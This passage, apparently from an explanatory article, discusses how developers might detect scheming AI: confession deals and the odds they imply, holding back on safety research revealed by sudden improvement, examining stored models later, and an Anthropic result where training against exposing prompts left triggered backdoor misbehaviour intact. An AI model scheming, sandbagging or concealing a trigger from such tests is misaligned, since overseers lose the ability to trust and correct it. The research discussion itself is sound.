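To tell the motives apart, people need situations where the motives lead to different choices and the AI believes the consequences are real. A credible deal is one such situation, because an AI with hidden goals has something to offer in exchange. A commenter on *Making deals with early schemers* suggests using an AI's answer to such an offer as evidence of whether it was scheming.

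Accepting an offer to confess would be much more informative than refusing it. Suppose an AI is equally likely to be caring or scheming, that 30% of schemers would accept, and that 2% of caring AIs would accept and confess to something untrue. An AI that accepts is about 94% likely to be scheming. An AI that refuses is only 58% likely to be caring, because most schemers would refuse too.

Confessions can be false because AIs often say what a prompt seems to invite. Finnveden recommends repeating an offer in very different words to see whether the answer stays the same. A sudden improvement in an AI's work would be better evidence than a confession, because an AI can't fake an ability it doesn't have. If an AI that had seemed mediocre at safety research became much better after accepting a deal, it had probably been holding back.

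Researchers could also look for motives inside the AI. They can test a method for this on models they have trained to have hidden goals, since they already know what those goals are. If today's methods aren't good enough, a developer can store an AI and examine it years later with better ones. Redwood Research's proposal relies on this when it delays most of the payment. An AI that expected such an examination would have some reason to behave well even when nobody could check its work at the time, but only if it also expected people to be in charge when the results came in.

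Testing an AI for bad behaviour can destroy evidence of its motives if the developer also penalises what the test reveals. Finnveden cites an Anthropic experiment on models that researchers had trained to misbehave when they saw a hidden trigger. During further training, prompts designed to expose the models drew out the bad behaviour up to 15% of the time. The training penalised it, and the models learned not to misbehave in response to those prompts, but they still misbehaved just as often when they saw the trigger. A developer who wants to learn an AI's motives should therefore avoid punishing it for revealing them.
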